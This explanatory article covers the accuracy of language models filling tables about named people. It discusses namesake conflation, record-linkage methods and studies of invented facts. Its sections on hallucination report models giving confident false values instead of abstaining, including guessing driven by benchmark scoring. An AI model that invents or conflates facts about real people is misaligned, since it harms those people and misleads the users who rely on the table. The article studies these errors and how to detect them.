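# How reliably language models answer attribute questions about long lists of named people

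## The task, the possible outcomes of each answer, and a worked list

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can fill in tables about people. A user pastes in a list, which might have fifty names or fifty thousand, and asks for the same facts about each person, such as employer, year of birth, political party and education. The model returns a column of answers. Some are wrong, and the user can't tell which ones by looking at them. The error rate depends heavily on who is on the list and how the user asks.

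The basic unit is the cell, which pairs one person with one attribute, such as a politician's year of birth. One person's cells make up a row, so a list of 1,000 people with four attributes has 4,000 cells. Each cell can be right or wrong on its own, though if the model has mixed up two people, the whole row is suspect. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) uses much the same unit, a triple of a person, a property and a value. It aims to establish which personal data a model holds, so that people can ask for that data to be deleted.

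### Who needs such tables

Political scientists use models to build datasets of politicians' careers, as Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026) did in *Agentic Framework for Political Biography Extraction*.

Global Witness, a campaign group, helps to identify fossil fuel lobbyists at the UN climate talks, and 52,305 people signed up for the 2024 talks in Azerbaijan. *How we used AI to help us find lobbyists at COP* (Calcea, 2025) explains how the group reduced the work by classifying the delegates' organisations, about 20,000 entries, instead of the individuals. For each organisation, a program searched the web and collected text. A small OpenAI model, gpt-4o-mini, read that text alongside a definition of a fossil fuel lobbyist and returned a verdict with an explanation and sources. Volunteers still classified every organisation by hand, and a second volunteer rechecked each positive, because the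 group was especially worried about wrongly accusing a company. Calcea reports that the model's first pass was useful to the group but gives no error rate, so its accuracy is unknown.

Researchers also use models to label people for their own studies. *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) needed the race and gender of every author in two datasets of quotations. Where no label existed, the researchers asked two models multiple-choice questions and used the answer the models agreed on. The researchers checked 200 authors by hand and found two with a wrong label. That 1% is encouraging, but it doesn't measure the models' errors alone, because many of the gender labels came from Wikidata, a public database. The prompt also required a letter and offered no "don't know" option, so the models had no proper way to abstain.

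Lists of signatories are another natural input. The Leiden Declaration has 4,443 signatories, and its public list shows details such as a post, an institution and either a verified email address or an ORCID, an identifier for researchers. The Future of Life Institute, which hosts open letters, verifies email addresses, filters out spam and duplicates, and has a staff member review signatures. These checks help establish whether a signature is genuine, but someone who wants to know where the signatories studied must still find that information for each name.

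### Where the answers come from

A model can answer closed-book, meaning from its training alone. It can also answer from documents the user supplies, such as CVs or encyclopedia pages, or from web search results.

Calcea gives a small example of the difference web search can make. Zefiro Methane, a methane abatement company, sent three delegates to the 2024 talks. Without search, Claude answered that it could be a research initiative studying methane emissions, and warned that it might be hallucinating details. ChatGPT searched the web first and gave a much more accurate answer. The example covers only one company and two models that are now old, but it fits the expected pattern that closed-book answers are weakest where little text about the subject exists.

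The source of an answer also matters for tracing an error. *Personal Data Accuracy is a Blind Spot in LLM Privacy Research* (Magnussen and Böhme, 2026) takes as its baseline that a good model preserves the information it has seen. By that standard, if a web page has the wrong birth year and the model copies it, the cell is wrong but the model is not at fault. If the page is right and the model changes the year, the error is the model's. Both errors harm whoever uses the table equally, but the first calls for better sources and the second for a better model or prompt.

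### What can happen in a cell

An attribute may have no value for a given person. For example, a living person has no date of death, and someone who never graduated has no university of first degree. If a value exists, the model can give the right value, a wrong value or no value. If none exists, the model can give a value anyway or give no value. An answer of "none" and an empty cell both count as giving no value, so there are five possible outcomes.

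- **Correct value.** The person has a value and the model gives it.
- **Wrong value.** The model gives a value that is false of the person, either because the true value is different or because there isn't one.
- **Correct "none".** The model answers that no value exists, and none does.
- **Wrong "none".** The model answers that no value exists, but one does.
- **Blank.** The model leaves the cell empty or answers "I don't know".

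The first four are committed answers. A blank is an abstention.

Unlike a blank, "none" is a claim about a person and can be false, but both tend to end up as an empty cell in a spreadsheet. For example, Kick Big Polluters Out, the coalition that publishes the lobbyist counts, considers only what delegates disclose on the official list, and it cannot classify as a lobbyist anyone who chose not to state a fossil fuel affiliation (*KBPO’s fossil fuel lobbyist research Method and FAQ’s*, 2025). Those delegates are unknowns, but a reader who subtracts the published count from the total attendance counts them all as "none".

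The two kinds of wrong value should also be counted separately. A model may name the wrong university, such as Bristol for a Leeds graduate, or it may name a university for someone who never took a degree. A question such as "Where did she take her first degree?" encourages the second mistake because it assumes she has a degree.

Four measures summarise a filled table.

- **Precision** is the share of the values given that are correct.
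- **Recall** is the share of the existing true values that the model gives correctly.
- **F1** is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and it is low if either of them is low.
- **Coverage** is the share of all cells with a committed answer, right or wrong.

Zhu and colleagues describe recall as measuring "coverage", which can mislead because a model that fills every cell but gets nearly all of them wrong has full coverage in the sense just defined and almost no recall. Precision and recall as defined here also ignore "none" answers, so a scorer who gives credit for a correct "none" will get different figures from the same table.

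### Why a wrong answer is wrong

Wrong cells that look alike can have quite different causes. Five causes account for most of the errors a user of such tables will meet. In the examples below, the actor and the first minister come from Magnussen and Böhme. The murder conviction comes from a legal complaint described in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, an October 2026 article by Jansen and Per Meyerdierks. The last two examples are invented.

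| Cause | Example | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Namesake | The actor Michael Jordan gets Brooklyn, the athlete's birthplace, instead of Santa Ana | The value is true of someone else with the same name |
| Confabulation | ChatGPT made up a murder conviction for a Norwegian man | No source supports the value for anyone of that name |
| Outdated fact | Nicola Sturgeon appears as Scotland's first minister in December 2024, after her resignation in 2023 | The value used to be true |
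| Wrong row | In a prompt about forty people, the eleventh person's university lands beside the twelfth | The value is true of a neighbour on the list |
| Inferred from the name | A Toronto graduate with the surname Kim gets a university in Seoul | The value suits the name, and no document about the person supports it |

Conflation is giving a person a fact that is true of a namesake, another person with the same name. It can be partial, with some facts belonging to the right person and others to the namesake. Magnussen and Böhme cite an answer in which one Senator Grundy served in the US Senate from 1829 to 1838 and again from 1929 to 1930, which combines two senators who served a century apart. The dates make this error obvious, but two living economists with the same name and similar careers would be much harder to tell apart.

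Confabulation is when a model lacks a fact and gives a specific false value instead. Readers are more likely to trust a specific answer, such as a named university and a graduation year, than a vague one, because it looks like it came from a record.

Inference from the name is hard to detect because it often gives the right answer. A model that guesses gender from a first name will be correct most of the time, and a hand check will pass those cells without showing that the model had no information about the individual. The errors fall mostly on people whose names are atypical for their group. *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) used a classifier to sort surnames into broad ethnic categories, but warns that surnames conflate national origin with ethnicity and do not capture how people identify themselves. It therefore used the labels only to compare whole groups, whereas a table of named people applies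 them to individuals.

Wrong "none" answers have causes too. A "none" under date of death goes out of date on the day the person dies.

### A finer sorting, and the law behind it

Magnussen and Böhme classify errors about people in more detail. They searched incident databases and the complaints of noyb, a European privacy group, but found very few documented cases, so they also drew on research about hallucination, errors about time and entities that share a name. Their taxonomy of "personal data accuracy failures" has eight dimensions: fact, role, relation, identity, time, location, context and inference. One error can fall under several of them.

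In the eight-category taxonomy, namesake errors belong under identity, outdated facts under time, and guesses based on a name under inference. Confabulations mostly belong under fact, which covers fabricated claims about a person. No category covers an answer in the wrong row, probably because the cases collected for the taxonomy were mostly statements about one person at a time. Location is a kind of attribute more than a kind of mistake, since a wrong birthplace can come from a namesake, a guess or confabulation. The taxonomy describes how a statement departs from the truth, but the causes of errors are more useful to someone repairing a table.

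The most useful dimension to borrow is relation. In one of the paper's examples, a model wrongly named Mark Walters as treasurer of a foundation that had given him an award. A similar error in a table would give the university where a professor now teaches as the one where she earned her first degree. The professor and the university have a real connection, but it is the wrong one for that column. If the model lacked the right fact, this counts as confabulation, but it is far harder to spot than a university picked at random, because a quick search for the two names together turns up plenty of pages.

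None of this corresponds exactly to "hallucination", the usual word for a model's false statements. Magnussen and Böhme compared three influential papers on hallucination and found that they disagree on what the word covers. None of the three papers mentions entities that share a name. A low hallucination score is therefore weak grounds for trusting a model with a list in which many people have the same name.

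Their taxonomy is based on the accuracy principle in data protection law. The EU's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) requires personal data to be "accurate and, where necessary, kept up to date", and requires every reasonable step to be taken to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. Most data privacy laws have a similar principle, according to Hallinan and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2020). In *Opinions can be Incorrect! In our Opinion*, they argue that the principle covers opinions about people as well as facts, so it would cover a column such as "is a lobbyist".

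Under this principle, the purpose of the data matters more than the cause of an error. A person's employer from last year is inaccurate in a mailing list but accurate in a table of where people worked last year. Leaving an answer blank avoids a false claim, but it can harm the person concerned when someone else imposes it. Microsoft's Copilot described the German journalist Martin Bernklau as the perpetrator of crimes that he had reported on from court. The remedy was a filter that stopped the model from using his name at all. Magnussen and Böhme object that this makes a journalist's work harder to find and takes away his say over how he appears.

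It is unsettled how far the principle applies to statements a model invents. Ireland's data protection regulator is now handling the complaint about the Norwegian man, and Jansen asks whether an invented statement about a real person is personal data, which has to be settled first. The article's answer depends on whether the statement appears fictional or factual. A university listed in a column headed "university of first degree" clearly appears factual. Correction is a separate difficulty. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) points out that the principle assumes someone can locate an error and correct it. That assumption suits a table, where anyone who knows that row 412 is wrong can change it, but it describes a trained model poorly.

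### An invented list of 1,000 people

Suppose a user gives a model 1,000 names and asks for one attribute, university of first degree, so each row has one cell. The people and results are invented. 900 of the people have a degree and 100 do not.

| Invented list | Correct value | Wrong value | "None" | Blank | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a first degree | 540 | 210 | 20 (wrong) | 130 | 900 |
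| Has no degree | not possible | 50 | 30 (correct) | 20 | 100 |
| Everyone | 540 | 260 | 50 | 150 | 1,000 |

The user sees only the model's answers: 800 university names, 50 answers of "none" and 150 blanks. The list doesn't show which people are graduates or which 260 of the named universities are wrong. Of the 50 people the model listed as having no degree, 20 have one. Of the 150 people it left blank, 130 graduated from a university and 20 did not.

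The model did worst on the smaller group, the 100 people without a degree. It invented a university for half of them and correctly answered "none" for only 30. A scorer who checks the model's answers only for known graduates will miss all 50 invented universities.

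## Deciding which person each name refers to

A question such as "Where did John Stewart get his first degree?" doesn't have one answer, because many people have that name. The user who pastes in a list has a particular John Stewart in mind, but the list gives the model only the name. If the model describes a different John Stewart, it can fill the row with facts that are true of him but wrong for the person the user meant.

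### How many people fit a description

Suppose one person in 200,000 has a given full name. In a country of 10 million, about 50 people then have that name, so the right person has about 49 namesakes. If birth years are spread evenly over about 60 years, an average of about 0.8 namesakes share the right person's birth year. Also specifying a town where one person in 20 lives reduces that average to about 0.04. A name and birth year will therefore fit a second person more often than not, but adding the town makes this rare.

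This multiplication assumes that the details are unrelated, but names are often related to birth year and place. First names go in and out of fashion. If everyone with this name was born within the same 15 years, knowing the birth year leaves 3.3 namesakes instead of 0.8. Surnames cluster by place, so knowing the town is least useful for telling apart people whose families have lived there for generations.

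Small risks also add up over a list. At an average of 0.04 chance matches per name, about 40 people outside a list of 1,000 names would fit an entry on it perfectly.

Namesakes affect a closed-book model's answers only if they appear in its training data, so even fifty people with the same name do no harm if nobody has written about them. A single famous namesake can lead the model to answer about the wrong person, especially if the training data contains little about the person on the list.

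### How statisticians decide whether two records match

Statisticians faced this problem long before language models, when they had to join two files about the same population without a common ID number. They call this task record linkage. It can produce false matches, which join records of different people, and missed matches, which leave records of the same person separate.

*A Theory for Record Linkage* (Fellegi and Sunter, 1969) set out the theory that the field still builds on. Its method has five steps.

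1. Compare two records field by field and note each outcome. An outcome can be as broad as "surname agrees" or as narrow as "surname agrees and is Brown".
2. For each outcome, estimate two probabilities. The first, m, is how often the outcome occurs when both records describe the same person. It is below 1 for agreement because clerks mistype names and people change them. The second, u, is how often the outcome occurs when the records describe different people, so for agreement it measures coincidence.
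3. Turn the two into a weight, log₂(m/u). Each additional point doubles the odds that the records belong together. A disagreement gets a negative weight, and a missing field gets zero.
4. Add up the weights of all the fields.
5. Compare the total with two cutoffs. A pair above the upper cutoff is a link and a pair below the lower one is a non-link. Anything between them is a possible link, which a person has to review.

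A rare name is much more useful than a common one because two different people are less likely to share it by coincidence. The weights below assume m = 0.95 for every agreement.

| Outcome | m | u | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare surname agrees | 0.95 | 1/100,000 | 16.5 |
| Common surname agrees | 0.95 | 1/100 | 6.6 |
| Surname disagrees | 0.05 | about 1 | −4.3 |
| Birth year agrees | 0.95 | 1/60 | 5.8 |
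| Town agrees | 0.95 | 1/20 | 4.2 |

Even a weight of 16.5 is not enough alone. In a file of 10 million people, the odds against any one record being the right one start at 10 million to one, a weight of about −23.3. A rare surname, a birth year and a town together add 26.6, which brings the odds to about ten to one in favour. With the common surname, the same birth year and town leave the odds at nearly a hundred to one against.

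Fellegi and Sunter proved that no other rule that uses the same fields and keeps to the same error rates leaves fewer pairs undecided than theirs. They wanted few undecided pairs because a person has to resolve each one by hand, which is expensive. The user first sets the two error rates, which are the share of non-matching pairs that the rule may link and the share of matching pairs that it may reject. The rule then ranks every possible pattern of agreement by m/u. It links pairs from the top of the ranking until it reaches the first limit, rejects pairs from the bottom until it reaches the second, and leaves the rest undecided. This works because patterns with the highest ratios give the most correct links for each false match.

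The approach worked well at scale in the 1990 US census. Winkler reports in *Machine Learning and Record Linkage* that computerised matching had a false-match rate of 0.2%, which the Census Bureau checked through extensive fieldwork. The process needed 200 reviewers for a few weeks, whereas earlier projections for a mostly manual process were 3,000 people for six months and a false-match rate as high as 5%. The pairs left for review came mainly from people in the same household whose records lacked both a first name and an age, so the computer had little information to tell them apart.

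Step 4 is the weak point because adding weights is valid only if the fields are independent among matching pairs and among non-matching pairs. In particular, two different people who happen to agree on one field must be no more likely than other non-matching pairs to agree on the next. Fellegi and Sunter expected the method to tolerate moderate violations when the files contain enough identifying information. Colleagues in one department violate the assumption badly because they share an employer, city and subject, so those three agreements should count for little more than one.

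### How often dates of birth agree by chance

A full date of birth is much stronger evidence than a year. Block (2018), in *Decision Rules and Error-Rate Estimation for Record Linkage Using a Probability Model*, measured this for Elections Canada, which keeps a national register of voters and updates it from other government files. For a typical date, 9 July 1963, the estimates are:

| Dates of birth on the two records | Same person | Different people |
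|---|---|---|
| Agree | 98.77% | 0.01% |
| Partly agree | 1.16% | 0.29% |
| Disagree | 0.07% | 99.70% |

The first column comes from a check of 49,000 records for mistakes. The second comes from counting how many voters on the register have each date of birth, and assumes that different people share a date only by chance. In Fellegi and Sunter's terms, full agreement has a weight of about 13. Partial agreement is still four times as likely when two records belong to the same person as when they belong to different people, so it is a reason to check the records again rather than reject the match.

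Block also objects to the cutoffs, because a total weight has no meaning outside the linkage process and users end up adjusting it by feel. The alternative is to calculate the probability that a pair is a match and compare it with an error rate that the user can tolerate. Let p be the share of true matches with a given outcome, q the share of non-matches with it, and r the share actually observed among all the pairs under consideration. Then

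P(same person) = [(q − r)/r] / [(q − p)/p].

Under the formula, how strongly a matching date of birth suggests that two records belong to the same person depends on how many other pairs also match. Suppose 10,000 pairs of records have the same common name and different addresses. About one of those pairs will agree on date of birth by chance. If 500 pairs agree, nearly all of them belong to people who moved house. If only two agree, each has about an even chance of being a coincidence.

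For Elections Canada, a false match is worse than a missed one because it corrupts a voter's record and is hard to undo, whereas a missed match can often be repaired later with new information. False matches are also worse in a table of attributes, where they can fill a whole row with plausible facts about the wrong person, while a missed match usually leaves a blank. How heavily to penalise each error depends on what the table is for.

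### Why a language model is not a linkage program

A closed-book model has no second file of records to match against the user's list. Nobody can look up a record for each John Stewart, compare it with the user's entry, and check the total score against a cutoff. Mistakes are also harder to review. A reviewer can see a clerk's false match by pulling up both records, but a model's answer gives only a university, so the reviewer has to guess which John Stewart it belongs to.

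A prompt that requires one value per name also removes the middle decision, "possible link", so the model gives an ambiguous name a definite answer that looks like all the others. Worse, the model can combine information about two people in one answer, whereas a linkage program has to choose a single record.

Chiang and Lee (2024) studied that kind of conflation in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*. Their dataset, AmbigBio, contains 500 ambiguous names from Wikipedia, each shared by 4.6 people on average. For each name, they retrieved five short Wikipedia passages, which could be about different people with that name, and told a model to write a biography from them. The passages kept their Wikipedia titles, some of which had labels such as "swimmer" in brackets that could help the model tell people apart.

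Several models merged people with the same name anyway. One biography of John Hemming, the explorer and historian of the Incas, contained only statements that were true of some John Hemming, but it included a physics degree from Magdalen College, Oxford, that belonged to another and a school that a third had attended.

That biography scored 100% on FActScore, a widely used measure of factual accuracy. FActScore breaks a text into single facts and calculates the share that a source such as Wikipedia supports, but it doesn't check whether the facts are about the same person. Chiang and Lee's corrected version, D-FActScore, first groups the facts that a reader would take to be about one person, then checks each group against only the Wikipedia entry that fits it best. The Hemming biography scored 71% on D-FActScore.

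Three human annotators applied both measures to 100 biographies from each of three models.

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | People whose facts appear, per text | People a reader would notice, per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 98.3% | 92.1% | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| Tulu 2, 13B | 91.9% | 83.2% | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Llama 2 Chat, 13B | 94.8% | 78.4% | 1.7 | 1.0 |

The two measures rank the models differently. Llama copied sentences accurately from the passages, which raises its FActScore, but it was poor at telling people apart. A much larger Llama model, with 70 billion parameters, scored only slightly better on an automatic version of the test (86.4% against 86.0%). Adding worked examples with ambiguous names to the prompt made no consistent difference.

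ChatGPT did best largely because it wrote a separate biography for each person it found. It couldn't do that in a spreadsheet, where a cell has room for one university, so its high score is weak evidence of how it would have handled a list.

When the passages covered several people with the same name but a model wrote about only one, it chose the most famous, measured by Wikipedia page views, only 45% to 55% of the time. These models were given the passages, and fame could matter much more for a model answering from memory.

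All of these models date from 2023 or earlier, so their scores are outdated, but the flaw in the scoring remains. Someone who checks a table cell by cell, and accepts any value that a web page supports for that name, will pass a row that mixes two people. The checker has to decide which person the name refers to first, and then check every cell in the row against that person.

### Two public cases

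In December 2025 a First Nation near Halifax cancelled a concert by the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac because a Google AI summary had falsely described him as a convicted sex offender. According to The Globe and Mail's *Fiddler Ashley MacIsaac has show cancelled over Google AI-generated misinformation* (2025), the summary blended his biography with that of another man with the same last name. The Canadian Press' *AI-generated content wrongly accuses fiddler Ashley MacIsaac of being sex offender* (2025) also traces the false content to articles about a man with that surname. The First Nation apologised, and MacIsaac says Google did too. Powless's *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit* (2026) reports that he sued Google for $1.5 million in February 2026 and dropped the suit in July.

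The reports mention only a shared surname, so a user can't rely on a distinctive first name to tell the two men apart. Both men were also from Atlantic Canada, but a matching region is weak evidence that a name refers to the same person when the surname is especially common there.

Knowing Machines' *Battle v. Microsoft* describes an earlier lawsuit involving two men whose first names differ only in the order of two letters. Jeffery Battle, an Air Force veteran, sued Microsoft in 2023 because Bing had merged him with Jeffrey Battle, who was convicted after trying to join the Taliban. Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* reproduces Bing's text, which introduced the veteran by his professional nickname, "The Aerospace Professor", and then continued, "However, Battle was sentenced to eighteen years in prison". Each statement was true of one of the men, but "However" made them read as facts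 about the same person.

### What later work adds

Models have some internal means of telling people apart. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) examined the internal representations that five small or older models compute as they read a name in a sentence. If a model distinguishes two people called Obama, its representations of the two should form separate clusters. On a summary score where 1 means complete separation, the models reached 0.8 to 0.9 for names that could refer to several people or things.

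Llama 2 7B used the surrounding sentence to distinguish between people or things that share a name. Its score for ambiguous names rose from 0.38 at the input to 0.87 eight layers later, after it had combined each name with its context. For example, the country of Georgia and the US state of Georgia were mixed together at the input but separate by the eighth layer. A bare list of names provides almost none of that context. The test also excluded anyone or anything with fewer than five mentions in the data, so it shows little about people who are rarely written about.

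A more recent test is closer to record linkage. Choi (2026), in *Beyond coauthorship*, built a database of 168,090 authors in transport research and needed to know which similar names belonged to one person. In the remaining 372 hard pairs, the names shared a surname and first initial, and the two authors had at least two co-authors in common. Choi gave Claude Haiku and Claude Sonnet the names, typical journals, three paper titles, the co-authors' surnames and whether each author had an ORCID. Each model classified each pair as "same", "different" or "unsure", which correspond to Fellegi and Sunter's three decisions.

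| | Sonnet: same | Sonnet: different | Sonnet: unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Haiku: same** | 37 | 0 | 5 |
| **Haiku: different** | 11 | 24 | 10 |
| **Haiku: unsure** | 106 | 83 | 96 |

The models agreed on 157 of 372 pairs (42%), not much above the 31% expected by chance from two independent judges who gave each answer as often as the models did. But only 11 of the disagreements were direct contradictions. In the other 204, one model gave a definite answer and the other was unsure. When both gave a definite answer, they agreed on 61 of 72 pairs.

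So the main difference was how many pairs each model left undecided, 285 for Haiku and 111 for Sonnet. In linkage terms, Haiku had a much wider gap between its two cutoffs. We can't judge whether either width is right without the true answers, which Choi had for only a few pairs. A user who switches models may see the number of ambiguous names double or halve even though the list hasn't changed.

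Agreement between models is useful evidence, but it doesn't guarantee a correct match. Both models answered "same" with a confidence of at least 0.8 for seven pairs, and Choi's manual review confirmed six. The seventh pair was Jeongheon Kim and Jaeik Kim, two researchers with different Korean given names. They shared co-authors because they came from the same research environment, and both models gave that more weight than the names. Choi recommends using the models to sort cases for human review, especially where surnames are common.

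### Spelling, transliteration and crowded names

One person can also appear under several names, which causes missed matches. Choi's confirmed pairs include "Labeau, F." with "Labeau, Fabrice" and "Crandall, Jeff R." with "Crandall, Jeff". Nicknames are riskier. In *Matching and Record Linkage*, Winkler notes that "Bobbie" can be short for Robert or Roberta. In the same chapter, Winkler considers "John K Smith, Jr" and "John Smith" on the same rural route. They could be one man, or the second could be the first one's father or grandfather, and comparing the spellings can't show which is true.

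Sakata and colleagues found that models also struggle when the same thing has different names. The models' scores on such names ranged from 0.66 to 0.8, and fell sharply when two names for the same thing had few letters in common. People who changed their surname on marriage or write under a pen name present this problem.

Transliteration can give different people the same name or split one person's documents among several spellings. Pinyin, the standard way to write Mandarin in Latin letters, usually appears without tone marks, so names that differ in Chinese characters can become identical in English. A single Chinese surname can also become Wang or Wong, depending on whether the family spells it from Mandarin or Cantonese, and one Arabic name can become Mohamed, Muhammad or Mohammed.

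People with common surnames are harder to tell apart. Roughly one South Korean in five has the surname Kim, so in a Korean file agreement on Kim has a weight of only about 2.2, against 16.5 for the rare surname above. Identification then depends almost entirely on the given name, and an initial isn't enough. In Choi's database, the main remaining source of error was people with common East Asian surnames and no ORCID. Tongji University in Shanghai alone has three senior transport researchers named Lijun Sun, and some of them have three or four co-authors in common. During development, the database had also split one Lijun Sun into five people. A stricter matching rule would have helped keep different researchers separate, but it would have made the splitting worse.

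Reference databases also contain these errors. Choi used OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research, where the main record for Long Chen listed more than 490 works from over 120 institutions and clearly combined several people. ORCID identifiers help, but only about 57% of the authors had one, some had two, and OpenAlex sometimes attached one to the wrong author. A list with many East Asian names will therefore need more review than a list of the same length with mostly rare surnames. Without that review, the resulting table will be less accurate for one group than another, and the errors will affect any comparison between them.

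### Preparing a list and checking identity

The first step is to clean the names. Surnames and given names should be in separate columns, because "Kim Jaeik" and "Jaeik Kim" are easy to confuse in the same file. Full given names are better than initials, and the original script is better still if the user has it. Known former names and alternative spellings should go in their own column.

Each name then needs identifying details, and extra details are most worth researching for common names. Suppose that 900 people on the invented list of 1,000 have names shared by 50 people each in a country of 10 million, while the other 100 have names shared by 5,000 people each. If the user already has everyone's birth year and town, about 37 namesakes of the 900 would still match by chance, compared with about 417 namesakes of the 100. Looking up occupations for just those 100 people would cut the 417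 to fewer than one, provided that one person in 500 has each occupation and that it is unrelated to the other details.

For a closed-book model, the best details are ones that documents about the person are likely to mention. An employer, a profession or a well-known work will usually help more than a town of residence. However, a detail that resembles the answer can cause errors. If the user supplies a professor's current university and asks where the professor earned a first degree, the model may repeat the current university. A reviewer should be suspicious of any answer that matches something in the prompt.

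Next, the prompt should have the model identify the person in each row before giving the attribute. The model can list the person's full name, occupation, country and birth year, along with any other people it can identify who fit the entry. The user can then compare these details with the original entry, which a closed-book answer alone doesn't allow.

A model can pass this check by copying details from the prompt. The user can prevent that by withholding one known detail. For example, the prompt can give the name, employer and profession but not the birth year, and the user can then compare the model's answer with the true year. A full birth date is a much better test than a year because it is much harder to guess. Guesses at the year will be right more often than the 1 in 60 above suggests, because a model can use someone's career to estimate their age to within a decade or so.

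The comparison leads to the same three decisions as before.

| What the model states about the person | Decision | What to do with the row |
|---|---|---|
| It gives the held-back detail correctly and names nobody else who fits | Link | Keep the answers for ordinary checking |
| It doesn't know the held-back detail, is slightly off, or names a second person who fits | Possible link | Mark the name as ambiguous and send it for review |
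| It clearly contradicts a detail that can't change, such as date of birth | Non-link | Remove every answer in the row |

In the last case, deleting only the cell that looks wrong isn't enough. If the model has identified the wrong person, its other answers for that name probably describe the wrong person too, and the ones that look reasonable are the hardest to catch later.

It is unclear how many errors this removes. Chiang and Lee deliberately left out any step that identifies the person first, so their results measure the problem without that step. A model could also identify the right John Hemming and still give him the other one's degree. On a long list, a reviewer can test for this by picking some of the linked rows and checking every cell in each row against a single biography of that person.

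Reviewers should see the reason for each mark, since different problems need different fixes. When two people both fit, the reviewer needs another identifying detail, and when a birth date is missing, the reviewer needs a document about the person. If the reviewer can't find it, the row should stay blank and keep its "ambiguous" mark, so that nobody later reads the blanks as "none".

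## What models know about little-known people, and what they guess

A model can identify the right person and still lack the fact the user wants. Models often guess a value in this case instead of leaving the cell blank. Two 2023 papers, one by Kandpal and colleagues and one by Mallen and colleagues, showed that models do worst on facts that rarely appear in their training data. Researchers call these facts the long tail, and they include facts about most people on a list of delegates, alumni or signatories.

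A model will get some answers about little-known people right by luck, or because the name gives the answer away. To judge what a model knows, a user has to compare how often it is right with how often it would be right if it knew nothing about the person except the name.

### Why a model invents a birthday

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, explain mathematically why models invent facts, using birthdays as their main example. Their argument concerns pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. They show that even if every sentence in that text were true, the model would still produce false ones.

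The argument starts from the idea that producing true statements is at least as hard as recognising them, because anyone with a model that writes statements can use it to sort true statements from false ones.

1. Collect a pile of statements. Half are true statements from the training text, and half are false ones picked at random from all the plausible false statements.
2. Look up the probability that the model gives each statement. If there are E possible false statements, label a statement "valid" when its probability is above 1/E and "error" otherwise.
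3. Count the share of the pile that this rule labels wrongly.

Both kinds of sorting mistake imply mistakes in writing. If the rule labels a false statement "valid", the model gives that statement a high probability and will often write it. If the rule labels true statements "error", the model gives each of them very little probability. But a well-fitted model gives everything below the cutoff about as much probability in total as it has in the training text, so false statements must take up what the true ones don't. The result is

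error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (share labelled wrongly) − V/E − δ.

V is the number of valid statements, so V/E is tiny when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, measures a weak form of calibration. It is the gap between how often the model writes statements above the cutoff and how often they occur in the training text. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large gap could improve its predictions by closing it.

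Suppose the training text never mentions someone's birthday. The model can do no better than give each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. That is just below the cutoff of 1/364, so the rule labels every date an error and misclassifies all the true statements, which are half of all the statements. The formula then gives a minimum error rate of 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%, which is consistent with a random guess being wrong 364 times in 365.

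### What facts seen once reveal

The birthdays missing from a training text can't be counted directly, but their share can be estimated from the birthdays that appear exactly once, using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of the birthday statements in a text concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else in it, then about 20% of further statements from the same source would concern people whose birthday the text hasn't given. The method uses the birthdays that appear once only to estimate what is missing, and the model may well remember them.

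Kalai and colleagues turn this into a second bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here s is the share of training statements whose fact appears exactly once, N is the number of training statements, and E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question. For birthdays, 2/E is about 0.5%. With a billion statements, the third term subtracts another 0.5%, so if s is 20% and δ is zero, the model gets at least 19% of birthdays wrong. With a million statements, the third term is 12%, and this minimum falls to about 8%. The paper proves that a calibrated model can get its error rate down to about s, so the bound is close to the best possible.

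Four assumptions limit how far this applies to a table of people.

- **The facts follow no pattern.** Birthdays come close to this. Universities fit less well, because a person's country and profession narrow down the options, and gender doesn't fit at all, because first names usually reveal it.
- **The training text is free of errors, and each fact has only one wording.** Real text breaks both conditions, which should make models worse than the bound suggests.
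- **Questions arrive in the same proportions as in the training text.** That text gives Einstein's birthday many times and a dentist's birthday once, if at all, but a list has one row for each of them. The share of facts that the model never saw can therefore be much higher for a list than s.
- **The model is calibrated in the sense above.** A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would make no errors, but its δ would be large.

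The last assumption is also why the argument covers only pretrained models. Later training can teach a model to decline much more often. On SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly, got 76.8% wrong and declined 2.6%. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly, got 20.8% wrong and declined the rest. When the researchers told both models that wrong answers carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini scored 21.8% and o4-mini 20.2%. The two models could therefore answer about the same number of questions correctly, but GPT-5-mini guessed far less unless told that errors carried no penalty. Kalai and colleagues think invented answers persist after later training partly because most benchmarks give no credit for declining, and they propose stating the penalty for errors in the question.

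Kalai and colleagues say that experiments by Miao and Kearns (2026) largely support the link between facts seen once and invented answers. But rarity can't be the only cause, because models have often invented references even though publication details tend to appear many times, on personal pages, CVs and reference lists. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores such details less reliably than a database would.

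### How steeply accuracy falls

Researchers can also use publications to measure the effect of fame, because citation counts show roughly how often people mention each paper. *Dreaming Up Authors* measured this effect in GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, none of which is a current model. The researchers gave each model the titles and years of 9,108 papers and asked who wrote them. They drew up to 100 papers from each of thirteen citation bands in each of eight fields, so that rarely cited papers wouldn't outnumber the rest.

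The error rate is the number of invented and missing authors divided by the number of distinct names across the true list and the model's list. If Ahmed, Brown and Cole wrote a paper and the model names Ahmed and Diaz, one of the four names is right and the error rate is 75%.

| | Papers with 0–2 citations | Most cited papers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | above 98% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | above 98% | 36% |
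| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | above 98% | 17% |

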